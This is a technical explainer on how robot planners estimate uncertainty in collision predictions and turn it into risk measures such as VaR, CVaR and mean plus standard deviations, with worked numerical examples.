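Suppose the slopes have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and λ_STD is 2. Although σ grows without limit as α increases, the adjusted logit falls by 0.4 for every unit of α, so P̃ goes to zero and the planner treats the plan as safe. With this weight, disagreement produces caution only if the standard deviation of the slopes is more than half the magnitude of their mean.

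### Dropout sampling

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network so that the others do not come to depend on them. Normally the builder turns it off after training. Dropout sampling, or Monte Carlo dropout, leaves it on:

1. Train one network, setting each hidden unit to zero with probability p at every training step.
2. At run time, evaluate the same image and plan M times, each time with a new random set of units switched off.
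3. Take the mean and standard deviation of the M logits.

This needs only one training run and one stored network, but it still takes M evaluations. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of networks that label image pixels, found diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 30 evaluations.

Every dropout sample is a variation on one trained network, so the samples tend to share its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues therefore warn that dropout underestimates uncertainty. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), which reviews the main estimators, agrees and describes dropout as generally less well calibrated than ensembles, meaning that its predicted errors match the actual errors less closely.

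The size of σ also depends on the dropout rate, p. If a unit in the last hidden layer adds c to the logit when it is on, randomly switching it on and off gives that contribution a standard deviation of |c|√(p(1 − p)). With the same weights, lowering the rate from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces this standard deviation from 0.40|c| to 0.22|c|, or by almost half, although the robot's knowledge of the scene has not changed. Anyone who changes the rate may have to choose λ_STD again.

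### Combining the two

Kahn and colleagues used both techniques together. They trained each network on its own bootstrap sample with dropout on, and at run time evaluated every network with several random sets of units switched off. The dropout rate was 0.2 in simulation, with the 50 networks, and 0.05 on the real robots, with the 5. The variance of the combined logits has two sources:

$$\sigma^2 = \text{variance between networks} + \text{average variance within a network}$$

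Dropout supplies the variance within a network cheaply, while the separately trained networks capture differences that dropout on a single network would miss.

*Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination for a four-legged robot. Its networks predict where the robot's feet will land, given the heights of the ground ahead and the commanded velocity. For each prediction, the method runs 3 networks with 20 dropout samples each and computes one variance over all 60 outputs.

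The 60 outputs carry less information than 60 independent ones would. If we treat the three networks as random draws from all the networks training could have produced, the pooled formula includes on average only 68% of the variance between networks, because the three networks lie closer to their own average than to the average of all possible networks. More dropout samples would not raise this share, which approaches two thirds as their number grows. A fourth network would raise it to about three quarters.

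### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new input and stored examples, and it gives σ by a formula instead of by sampling:

1. Choose a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades.
2. Compute the matrix K of similarities between all N training inputs, and add the noise variance s² to its diagonal.
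3. For a new input x, compute the list k_* of its similarities to the training inputs. The prediction and its variance are

$$\mu = k_*^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2 = k(x,x) - k_*^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}k_*$$

where y holds the training labels and I is the identity matrix. (For yes-or-no labels, the process models the logit, and the formulas have to be approximated.)

For an input unlike any example, all the similarities are close to zero and σ² approaches its highest value, k(x, x). A Gaussian process with such a kernel is therefore guaranteed to have high predictive uncertainty far from its data, but a neural network is not.

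The length-scale ℓ determines how quickly σ rises with distance from the training data. With one noise-free example and a maximum σ of 1, σ at a distance of 2 metres is 0.99 if ℓ is 1 metre but 0.47 if ℓ is 4 metres. The training data are little help in choosing ℓ for a place they do not cover. When Lawal and colleagues used familiar data to choose between kernels, the choice raised or lowered the share of true values inside the 95% intervals on unfamiliar data by up to 47 percentage points. In some cases the intervals contained every true value only because they were twice as wide as the quantity's whole range.

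The exact computation grows with the cube of N, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Lawal and colleagues switched to an approximation with 200 representative points when they had more than 2,000 examples. Images are also difficult to handle, because the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they show similar places.

### Splitting the variance

If each of several networks outputs a prediction μ and a variance s², the total variance is the sum of two parts:

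$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

For a collision predictor in which each network outputs a collision probability p, the two parts of the predictive variance are Var[p] and E[p(1 − p)]. They always add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability across the networks.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner approaches a cat that moves out of the way one time in three. Three well-trained networks all predict a collision probability of 2/3, so the epistemic variance is zero and the aleatoric variance is 0.22. When the robot approaches an unfamiliar object instead, two networks predict 1 and the third predicts 0. The mean is still 2/3 and the total variance is still 0.22, but all of the variance is now epistemic. A penalty on the total variance would therefore be the same in both cases.

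The penalty should use only epistemic uncertainty. Penalizing aleatoric uncertainty would keep the robot slow near the cat forever and count the same risk twice, since the average prediction already includes the chance that the cat stays put. Kahn and colleagues' formula meets this requirement because sd[f] measures only differences between the networks' outputs.

In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates don't separate as cleanly. In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to pass one pedestrian. They then tested it with noisy observations, which should have raised mainly the aleatoric estimate, and with additional pedestrians, which should have raised mainly the epistemic one. They compared 20 dropout samples with an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, and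 concluded that the dropout estimates could be used to distinguish the two sources of uncertainty but the ensemble's could not.

The results of Flögel and colleagues only partly support dropout. Observation noise raised dropout's epistemic estimate for the robot's heading by a relative 2.00 per unit of noise and its aleatoric estimate by only 0.57. They explain that a noisy scene is partly unfamiliar to a robot trained without noise. More pedestrians raised the aleatoric estimate by 0.90 per person, although the pedestrians were meant to test novelty. The ensemble reacted much less than dropout to nearly every disturbance, which contradicts the usual ranking of the two methods. One possible reason is that they raised the dropout rate from 0.1 in training to 0.5 at run time. They found this rate crucial to separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

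### Why the spread is taken on the logits

Suppose three networks return logits of −10, −6 and −2 for the same plan, which correspond to probabilities of 0.005%, 0.25% and 12%. For both logits and probabilities, the table shows the mean plus two standard deviations and the resulting speed, using the squared task cost with a target of 1.6 metres per second and a collision weight of 5.

| | On the logits | On the probabilities |
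|---|---|---|
| Mean | −6 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 3.27 | 0.06 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Pessimistic collision probability | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Best speed (m/s) | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The logistic function causes the difference. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.0025 at a logit of −6, so changing the logit by one unit moves the probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. Converting logits to probabilities therefore removes most of the disagreement between the first two networks. The sum computed from the probabilities can also exceed 1. Two networks that return 10% and 90% have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.3.

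These figures come from dividing the sum of the squared deviations by the number of networks, 3. Dividing by one less, as statisticians do for small samples, raises the standard deviation of the logits to 4 and the pessimistic probability from 0.63 to 0.88. With 50 networks, the choice would hardly matter.

Using logits can also make the robot slow down slightly, and unnecessarily, when all the networks predict that the way is clear. For example, if the networks return −12, −8 and −4, each predicts a risk below 2%, yet the pessimistic probability is 19%. Training keeps pushing the logits of easy examples further from zero, and it may push some networks' logits further than others'. Part of σ can therefore reflect differences in how strongly the networks predict that the way is clear.

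### Estimates from a single evaluation

For a large network, even five evaluations may take too long. Evidential learning changes the network's output so that one evaluation gives a prediction and both its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *ELLIPSE* (2026), a method for predicting a robot's waypoints, uses it because repeated evaluations would be too slow for real-time control. *Conformal Fusion* cites a proof that the training loss does not determine the epistemic part, so two networks can reach the same loss with different epistemic estimates. A network that outputs its own variance has much the same weakness.

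A last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a network that is already trained. Its final layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. The method treats those final weights as uncertain, with a covariance matrix Σ that it derives from how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. If φ is the list of hidden-unit outputs, the variance of the logit is

$$\sigma^2 = \varphi^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi$$

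Kahn and colleagues' predictor has 40 units in its last hidden layer, so Σ would be a matrix of about 40 by 40, and σ would take almost no time to compute. *Conformal Fusion* cites a comparison from 2021 in which this method was almost as well calibrated as ensembles. However, all the earlier layers stay fixed. If they map a glass door and an open passage to the same φ, σ will be the same for both.

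*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained robot policies (networks that output movements directly) and uses σ to detect failures while the robot works. An improved version of the Laplace layer lowered its detection-time score on one set of manipulation tasks from 0.514 to 0.474 (lower is better), but not every estimator in the comparison benefited from the new layer.

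### Comparisons on unfamiliar inputs

Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM\**, compared several estimators on networks that predict distances from a single camera image. They trained the networks on one collection of indoor scenes and tested them on 100 video sequences from another. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood and a calibration error (lower is better for both), and the energy and memory that the uncertainty estimate adds.

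| Estimator | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Energy per image (mJ) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1,857 | 1,245 |
| Ensemble of 10 with mostly shared weights | 2.15 | 0.22 | 1,580 | 2 |
| Evidential output | 3.51 | 0.22 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Dropout, 10 samples | 3.87 | 0.24 | 1,854 | 0.01 |
| Variance output only | 4.10 | 0.24 | 10 | 0.01 |
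| Variance output plus disagreement between views | 1.11 | 0.13 | 61 | 0.04 |

All the networks were about equally accurate, so the differences come mainly from the uncertainty estimates. Dropout used as much energy as the full ensemble and was barely better than the variance output alone. The ensemble was much better, but on a computer made for robots it added 252 milliseconds to the 27 that a single prediction takes. A quadrotor moving at 1.6 metres per second flies 45 centimetres in those 279 milliseconds.

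The method in the last row, from Sudhakar and colleagues, compares the predicted position of the same surface in successive video frames and raises the uncertainty where the positions disagree. It requires knowing how the camera moved, assumes that nothing else moves, and may miss an error that is the same from every angle. It also requires a map of distances, which a network that predicts collision probability directly from an image does not produce.

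Lawal and colleagues found no such clear winner when they compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. In their hardest test, they trained on one range of conditions and tested outside it, for instance on a power plant during hotter weather than any in the training data. They detected no systematic difference in rank between the methods. For the 11 methods that always give an interval, intervals that should contain the correct value 95% of the time did so only 40% to 75% of the time on average. If the errors were normally distributed around the predictions, this would mean that the standard deviations were too small by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7.

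The ensembles ranked the errors correctly but underestimated their size. For a planner, this is less harmful than ranking them incorrectly, because a larger λ_STD can compensate for a σ that is too small by a constant factor. But the factor was close to one on familiar data and much larger on unfamiliar data, so a λ_STD that is right for an unfamiliar room will be too high for a familiar corridor.

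On familiar inputs, the choice of estimator may hardly matter. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared seven estimators on first-person video, including dropout, an ensemble of three networks, and simple measures computed from one network's output probabilities. Their rank correlations with actual errors were similarly weak, at about 0.26 to 0.30. Dropout and the simplest measure led to the same decision to act or defer in at least 97.8% of cases. Even if an ensemble performs no better than a single network on familiar test data, it may still be worth the extra computation in an unfamiliar place.

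### Calibrating σ against errors

Comparing σ with the network's errors during training can correct its size. Singh and colleagues add two terms to the usual loss. The first penalises overconfidence by the amount that the squared error exceeds σ². The second rescales the errors in each training batch to a fixed range of target uncertainties, then penalises the distance between σ² and its target and rewards correlation between the two. The largest error in a batch always gets the highest target, whether it is 5 or 50 centimetres, so this term makes σ better suited to ranking predictions than to estimating their errors in centimetres.

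They trained only on flat ground, so the training data for both terms includes no errors from steps or slopes. To test the estimate on other terrain, they used it to mark unfamiliar stretches of ground and compared the errors inside and outside these stretches. In all nine simulated cases, the errors were larger in the marked stretches, by up to 10 centimetres. On the real robot, the errors were larger in the marked stretches in only three of nine cases, but the estimate separated hard from easy ground better than a simple measure of roughness in eight of the nine.

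Conformal prediction instead corrects a finished model, using errors on examples that the model did not train on:

1. Set aside n examples before training.
2. Compute the size of the model's error on each of them and sort the results.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ and take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For 99 examples and a miss rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest.
4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to obtain an interval.

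The interval contains the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ, for any model and any distribution of errors, if the new example and the held-out examples are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when all of them come at random from the same building. The method also needs a measured quantity such as clearance, because an interval around a yes-or-no collision label is of little use to the planner.

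This basic version produces an interval of the same width everywhere, so it cannot make a robot slow down only in unfamiliar places. Dividing each error by σ before sorting fixes this, because the interval becomes the prediction plus or minus qσ, where q is the scaled error at the chosen rank. If q is 3.5 for a 95% interval, instead of the 1.96 of a normal distribution, σ was too small by a factor of about 1.8.

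Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, use a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit directly, and then widen both by a conformal correction. To cope with changing conditions, they also adjust the miss rate after every step:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \delta_k + \eta\,(\delta - e_k)$$

where e_k is 1 if the last interval missed the correct value and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers δ_k by 0.0095 and so widens the next intervals, while a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nineteen hits.

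They ran 100 trials in each simulated setting, with random disturbances to the robot's motion. Without the correction, a receding-horizon planner never finished safely with a wheeled robot and finished safely in 40% to 45% of trials with a quadrotor. With the correction, every trial was safe, and the adaptive limits let the robots pass closer to the obstacle than a fixed-width interval did. But the disturbances were aleatoric, and the planner used the interval as a hard limit instead of adding it to a cost, so the result is only indirect evidence for Kahn and colleagues' method.

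The adjustment guarantees the right miss rate only as an average over time. With the values above, the shortfall is at most 6/K after K steps, or one percentage point after 600 steps. Several misses can still occur in a row just as the robot enters an unfamiliar room. The robot must also find out the correct value after each step. It can measure its own motion, but *ELLIPSE* points out that for waypoints a person would usually have to supply the correct values.

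Lawal and colleagues also tested a weighted version of conformal prediction, which gives more influence to held-out examples that resemble the new input. When too few examples resemble it, the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to giving no estimate. This happened for 85% of the points in the hardest tests. The finite intervals contained close to the intended 95% of correct values on average, but only 67% on one dataset, which covered the strength of concrete. Computing the weights requires inputs from the new conditions, so a robot would first have to collect some images in the unfamiliar room. A planner could treat an infinite interval as P̃ = 1 and slow to 0.27 metres per second, but in a new building it might then drive that slowly almost everywhere.

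## Choosing how to measure risk

To compare candidate plans, the planner reduces the ensemble's logits for each plan to one number, using a rule called a risk measure. Kahn and colleagues use the mean plus λ_STD standard deviations. Several alternatives from finance and control engineering can rank the same plans differently.

The risk measure here applies to the logits that different plausible models compute for one plan, so the uncertainty is about which model is right. In finance, a risk measure usually applies to a distribution of possible losses.

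### The main alternatives

*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) divides planners into those that use the average cost, the worst case, or something in between. It describes a rescue robot that must choose between a route through rubble, where it might get stuck, and a detour that delays help. A planner that minimises the average cost may choose a route with a small chance of ending the mission, while a worst-case planner may find no acceptable route.

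For an ensemble, the **worst-case** measure is the highest logit from any network. One high logit is enough to slow the robot, because it isn't averaged with the others. However, the result depends on the size of the ensemble. If the logits are normally distributed, the highest of 5 is on average 1.16σ above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.25σ above it. Adding networks to get a better estimate of σ would therefore also make the robot more cautious.

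**Mean plus variance** comes from Markowitz's model of investment portfolios, and Lütjens and colleagues used a version of it for their pedestrian-avoiding robot. Because it squares the spread, it barely penalises small disagreements and heavily penalises large ones. In the strange room from the earlier examples (average logit −4, σ = 3), adding two thirds of the variance has the same effect as adding two standard deviations, and the robot flies at 0.30 metres per second. In the familiar corridor (average logit −4, σ = 0.5), it flies at 1.45 metres per second, compared with 1.29 when two standard deviations are added. But squaring also magnifies errors in σ. If five networks give half the true σ, the planner applies only a quarter of the intended penalty.

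**Value at risk** (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of outcomes exceed. It is easy to explain, because limiting it is the same as limiting the probability of a bad event. But it ignores how far the worst outcomes exceed it. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) compares two controllers. The first has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 30%, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second.

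**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of outcomes. For these two controllers it is 2.67 and about 6.7 billion. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. However, a small ensemble cannot estimate the tail of the distribution well enough for CVaR, because with five networks the worst 5% is just the one network that predicts the highest cost.

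VaR ignores how far values lie beyond its threshold, but this matters less for a collision probability than for a sum of money, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the threshold is 0.88, the models beyond it can predict a probability at most 0.12 higher. Majumdar and Pavone accept that limits on probability are suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions.

**Mean plus standard deviations** requires only two numbers, which even a small ensemble can estimate roughly, and the penalty has the same units as the logit. The penalty's weight λ also corresponds to a probability that depends on the shape of the distribution.

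### Translating λ into a probability

If the logits are normally distributed, 16% of them lie above the mean plus one standard deviation and 2.3% lie above the mean plus two. With no assumption about the shape, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$P(f \ge \mu + \lambda\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+\lambda^2}$$

where μ is the mean of the logits. The limit is 50% for λ = 1 and 20% for λ = 2.

An ensemble can reach this limit. Suppose four networks return −5.5 and the fifth returns +2. The mean is −4 and σ is 3, as in the strange room, and one output in five is exactly two standard deviations above the mean. *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (2024) shows that the worst case always has this form, with two possible values and the rarer one far from the mean.

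In any set of five numbers, the largest is at most two standard deviations above the mean. With five networks and no dropout, λ = 2 therefore always gives an adjusted logit at least as high as the most pessimistic network's. In an ensemble of 50, one network's logit can be as much as seven standard deviations above the mean, so λ = 2 may give an adjusted logit well below it.

The table gives the number of standard deviations to add to the mean for several levels of α. Each CVaR entry is the height of the bell curve at the VaR divided by α, following the formula for a normal distribution in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018).

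| α | VaR, normal | CVaR, normal | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

The last column is √((1 − α)/α). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves that this multiplier gives the highest possible VaR and CVaR for a known mean and standard deviation. The mean plus two standard deviations can therefore be the VaR of a normal distribution at 2.3%, its CVaR at somewhat under 6%, or an upper limit on the CVaR of any distribution at 20%.

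Protecting against every possible distribution shape slows the robot, especially in familiar places. Raising λ from 1.64 to 4.36 reduces its speed from 0.35 to 0.27 metres per second in the strange room, and from 1.33 to 0.94 in the familiar corridor. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar trade-off when training a policy under a limit on VaR. It replaces the limit with a stricter one based on Cantelli's inequality, so every policy that meets the new limit also meets the original, but fewer policies qualify.

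These percentages assume that σ is right. If σ is too small by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, as the hardest tests by Lawal and colleagues suggest, λ = 2 leaves between 12% and 29% of a normal distribution above the line instead of 2.3%.

### From logits to probabilities

The logistic function always increases, so it preserves the order of the predictions. If 2.3% of the logits lie above +2, then 2.3% of the corresponding collision probabilities lie above L(+2) = 0.88. For normally distributed logits, P̃ is therefore an exact quantile of the collision probability, even though the planner computes it from the logits. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) also relies on this preservation of order when it takes a function that turns an investment loss into a reward or penalty and applies it to the VaR of the loss.

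With λ = 2 in the strange room, the planner uses a collision probability that about 2.3% of plausible models would exceed.

Averages do not convert from logits to probabilities in this way. At α = 5%, the CVaR of the strange room's logits is +2.19, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90, but the average of the worst 5% of the probabilities is about 0.86. An engineer who wants the CVaR of the collision probability has to convert every logit to a probability before averaging.

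### Six axioms for a risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone ask which properties a risk measure should have before anyone trusts a robot to use it. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The risk is the size of the deposit, and it should satisfy six axioms:

1. **Monotonicity:** if one plan never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
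2. **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost of 10 to a plan raises its risk by exactly 10.
3. **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every possible cost doubles the risk, so a change of currency does not affect the ranking.
4. **Subadditivity:** the risk of two costs together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.
5. **Comonotone additivity:** if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks.
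6. **Law invariance:** two plans with the same probabilities of the same costs have the same risk.

VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a total cost can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Suppose each of two corridors independently has a 4% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of zero. A route through both has a 7.8% chance of costing at least 100, so its VaR is 100, and a planner that assessed the corridors one at a time would miss this risk.

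CVaR satisfies all six axioms. So do the plain average, which is CVaR at α = 100%, and the worst case, which is the limit of CVaR as α approaches zero. Every measure that satisfies all six is a weighted average of CVaRs at different values of α.

Majumdar and Pavone consider axioms 1, 2, 3 and 6 appropriate for any robot. They are less sure about 4 and 5, which concern the benefit of spreading risk. For example, a humanoid robot that has to keep its torso upright while looking at a target cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

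### Preferring a plan that is never cheaper

Mean plus variance violates monotonicity, as Majumdar and Pavone show with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on the disturbance. The second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The second controller's cost is higher under the first disturbance and the same under the other three, so nobody should prefer it, yet it has the lower mean plus variance.

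The first controller has a mean cost of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, for a total of 3.75. The second has a mean of 2.75 and a variance of 0.69, for a total of 3.44. A robot that minimises the mean plus the variance therefore chooses the second. The possibility of a cost of 1 counts against the first controller because it increases the variance.

Using the standard deviation does not fix the problem. The standard deviations are 1.12 and 0.83, so the totals are 2.5 + 1.12 = 3.62 and 2.75 + 0.83 = 3.58. The second controller still has the lower total, and would for any λ above 0.87.

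| Risk measure | First controller | Second controller | Axioms it violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.50 | 2.75 | None |
| Mean plus variance | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 3.62 | 3.58 | 1, 5 |
| Mean plus upward deviation | 3.29 | 3.39 | 5 |
| VaR, α = 5% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 4 | 4 | None |
| Worst case | 4 | 4 | None |

Mean plus variance satisfies law invariance and also translation invariance, since adding a constant to every cost leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone list only law invariance. Mean plus standard deviation satisfies translation invariance, positive homogeneity, subadditivity and law invariance. It violates comonotone additivity because two costs can rise and fall together without being proportional, which can make the standard deviation of their sum smaller than the sum of their standard deviations.

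*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) shows that a mean plus a penalty for spread is monotone only if the penalty never exceeds the distance from the mean to the worst outcome. A rare, very good outcome can make the standard deviation any number of times larger than that distance, so if any distribution is possible, mean plus λ standard deviations violates monotonicity for every positive λ. With n equally weighted networks, it is monotone up to λ = 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five networks and 0.14 for fifty. Kahn and colleagues used λ = 2 on the real quadrotor, which is well above both limits.

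This can happen to a collision predictor. Suppose all five networks return a logit of −2 for a plan to the left. For a plan to the right, four return −2 and the fifth returns −12. No network predicts a higher risk on the right than on the left. But the logits on the right have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 4, so with λ = 2 the adjusted logit is +4 and P̃ is 0.98. On the left, P̃ is 0.12. The planner turns left, or slows to 0.27 metres per second if it can only go right, because one network predicts a much lower risk on the right than the others do.

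This cannot happen when the logits are normally distributed, because the mean plus λσ is a quantile and quantiles are monotone. The flaw matters when the distribution has a long tail on the safe side. It can make the robot drive more slowly than necessary, which only delays it, or turn unnecessarily, which can take it along a slightly riskier path. But σ can only raise P̃, so the flaw never gives a low score to a plan with a high average logit.

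A builder can avoid the problem by counting only deviations above the mean, as in the fourth row of the table. On the right, this gives an adjusted logit of −2.21, which is correctly below the −2 on the left. However, the upward deviation satisfies Han and colleagues' condition only with a weight of 1 or less, and for normally distributed logits a weight of 1 adds just 0.71σ. The robot would then fly at 0.96 metres per second in the strange room. The CVaR of the logits is monotone at every α, so the user can choose as much caution as they want, provided the ensemble is large enough to estimate the CVaR.

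### Adding up risk over several steps

Many planners predict a cost for each step of the horizon. If the predicted cost has standard deviation σ at each of six steps and the planner adds σ every time, it adds 6σ in total. This equals the standard deviation of the summed cost only if the errors at all six steps rise and fall together. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the sum is √6 σ, or about 2.4σ. A planner that adds 2σ per step then adds 12σ in total, which is almost five standard deviations of the summed cost.

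The better approximation depends on the source of the uncertainty. Gusts of wind are nearly independent from one second to the next, but an ensemble's disagreement about a glass wall is correlated across steps, because a network that misjudges the wall at the first step will probably misjudge it at the next five. For the wall, 6σ is therefore the better approximation of the spread of the sum. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of steps, the spread is 4.6σ.

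To avoid assuming a value for the correlation, the planner can add up each network's predicted cost over the whole plan and then take the standard deviation of these totals. The issue does not arise in Kahn and colleagues' planner because its network makes one prediction for the whole horizon.

The choice of risk measure is also complicated by the robot learning more as it moves. A risk measure is time-consistent if it never ranks one plan as riskier than another today when it is certain to reverse that ranking tomorrow. CVaR of the total cost is not time-consistent, as Majumdar and Pavone illustrate with an example where α = 2/3.

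A simpler example uses the same α. Suppose a robot may enter a building only if the CVaR of its cost, measured against a budget, is at most zero. The door leads to either a hallway or a workshop, with equal probability. In the hallway, the possible costs are 1, −1 and −1, all equally likely, and the worst two average 0. In the workshop, they are 10, −10 and −10, and the worst two also average 0. The plan is therefore acceptable in either room. But before the door opens, there are six equally likely outcomes, and the worst four are 10, 1, −1 and −1. These average 2.25, so the robot may not enter.

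The planner can obtain a time-consistent measure by working backwards. It computes the risk of the last step, adds that risk to the cost of the step before, computes the risk of the sum, and so on until it reaches the present. In the example, each room has a risk of 0, so the risk at the door is also 0 and the robot enters.

If the costs of six steps are independent and normally distributed, working backwards with CVaR at 5% adds 2.06σ at every step. Adding a multiple of σ per step is then time-consistent, although it overstates the spread of the total. Majumdar and Pavone recommend working backwards but admit that the result is harder to interpret than the risk of a total cost. Over the quadrotor's short horizon of 1.5 seconds, the choice between working backwards and measuring the risk of the total probably makes little difference.

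### Averaging over models instead

A Bayesian would object to adding any penalty for σ. To a Bayesian, each model in an ensemble is a guess about the world with some probability of being right. The probability of a collision is then the average of the models' collision probabilities, and this average already depends on how much the models disagree.

In the strange room, a planner that ignores σ converts the average logit of −4 to a collision probability of 0.02. If it converts each logit first and then averages the probabilities, it gets about 0.13. The result is higher because the logistic function keeps probabilities above zero, so a model with a logit of −7 can lower the average probability only slightly, while a model with a logit of +2 has a probability of 0.88 and raises it much more. With λ = 2, P̃ is also 0.88, about seven times the average probability.

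With λ_STD = 0, Kahn and colleagues' formula is therefore not the Bayesian one, because it averages the logits before converting them to a probability. In the strange room, averaging the probabilities instead has about the same effect as λ = 0.7, and the robot flies at just under 1 metre per second. But averaging the probabilities differs from penalising σ when the predicted chance of a collision is above one half. With an average logit of +2 and σ = 3, averaging lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.72, so uncertainty makes the robot fly faster, which a penalty on σ never does.

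The Bayesian argument is strong because the collision cost is proportional to the probability of collision. If the models are weighted correctly and the cost describes the damage correctly, the plan with the lowest expected cost is the best one. It then makes no difference whether all the models predict a 13% chance of collision or one in eight predicts a certain collision and the rest predict none, so an additional penalty for uncertainty needs a justification.

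A higher collision weight already expresses a stronger wish to avoid damage, so that wish alone doesn't justify the uncertainty penalty. To slow the robot to 0.30 metres per second in the strange room by averaging alone, λ_COLL would have to rise from 5 to about 35. The speed in the familiar corridor would then fall to 0.94 metres per second, compared with 1.29 when the planner uses λ = 2 and the original weight. Because the penalty changes the relative speeds in familiar and unfamiliar places, it has to be justified by something about the uncertainty estimate or something the cost leaves out.

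One such justification is that the ensemble is a poor approximation of all plausible models. If its members share a mistake, their average will contain it too. Akella and colleagues point out that CVaR, like every measure that satisfies the first four axioms, equals the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions. At α = 20%, the set includes every distribution that gives no model more than five times its original weight. With five networks, the worst distribution puts all the weight on the most pessimistic network. Using CVaR is reasonable if one believes the models' weights could be wrong by about a factor of five.

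Another justification for the penalty is that slowing down gives the robot time to learn. At 0.30 metres per second, the robot captures several new images before reaching an obstacle that it would hit within a second at full speed. Kahn and colleagues' planning cost does not include the value of these images, or of the training data from a gentle collision. A full Bayesian planner would include both by working out what it might observe and how it would react. That takes far more computation than scoring 190 fixed plans, so the penalty can be seen as a substitute.

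People also tend to avoid bets with unknown probabilities, which Majumdar and Pavone discuss as ambiguity aversion. This tendency may explain why a cautious robot seems sensible, but it does not show that the caution is worthwhile.

### Learning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian view to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from recorded data. Most methods in this field subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the predicted reward, much as Kahn and colleagues add one to the predicted risk.

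The first example is a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data cover only machine 0, which pays out half the time. The members of an ensemble trained on these data disagree about ten times as much on machine 1 as on machine 0. A system with a large enough penalty on this disagreement therefore plays machine 0 forever, however good machine 1 is. In the 100-round test, the Bayesian system tries machine 1 briefly and then stays with the better machine. It loses a little when machine 1 is worse, but gains much more when machine 1 is better.

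For simulated robots, they train an ensemble of 100 models and a policy with a memory that lets it adapt to what it observes. Each imagined run uses one model throughout and often lasts 64 to 512 steps, whereas earlier methods usually stopped after a few. Without a penalty, short runs made the system greatly overestimate its future reward, and performance often collapsed to near zero. The method still uses σ to end an imagined run when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data.

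Across 33 datasets, the method had the best average score on 7, though only 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. It averaged somewhat less than the best penalised method on simulated walking and running (80.1 against 83.6), and far less on a maze task (28.8 against 64.9). It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor or fairly varied.

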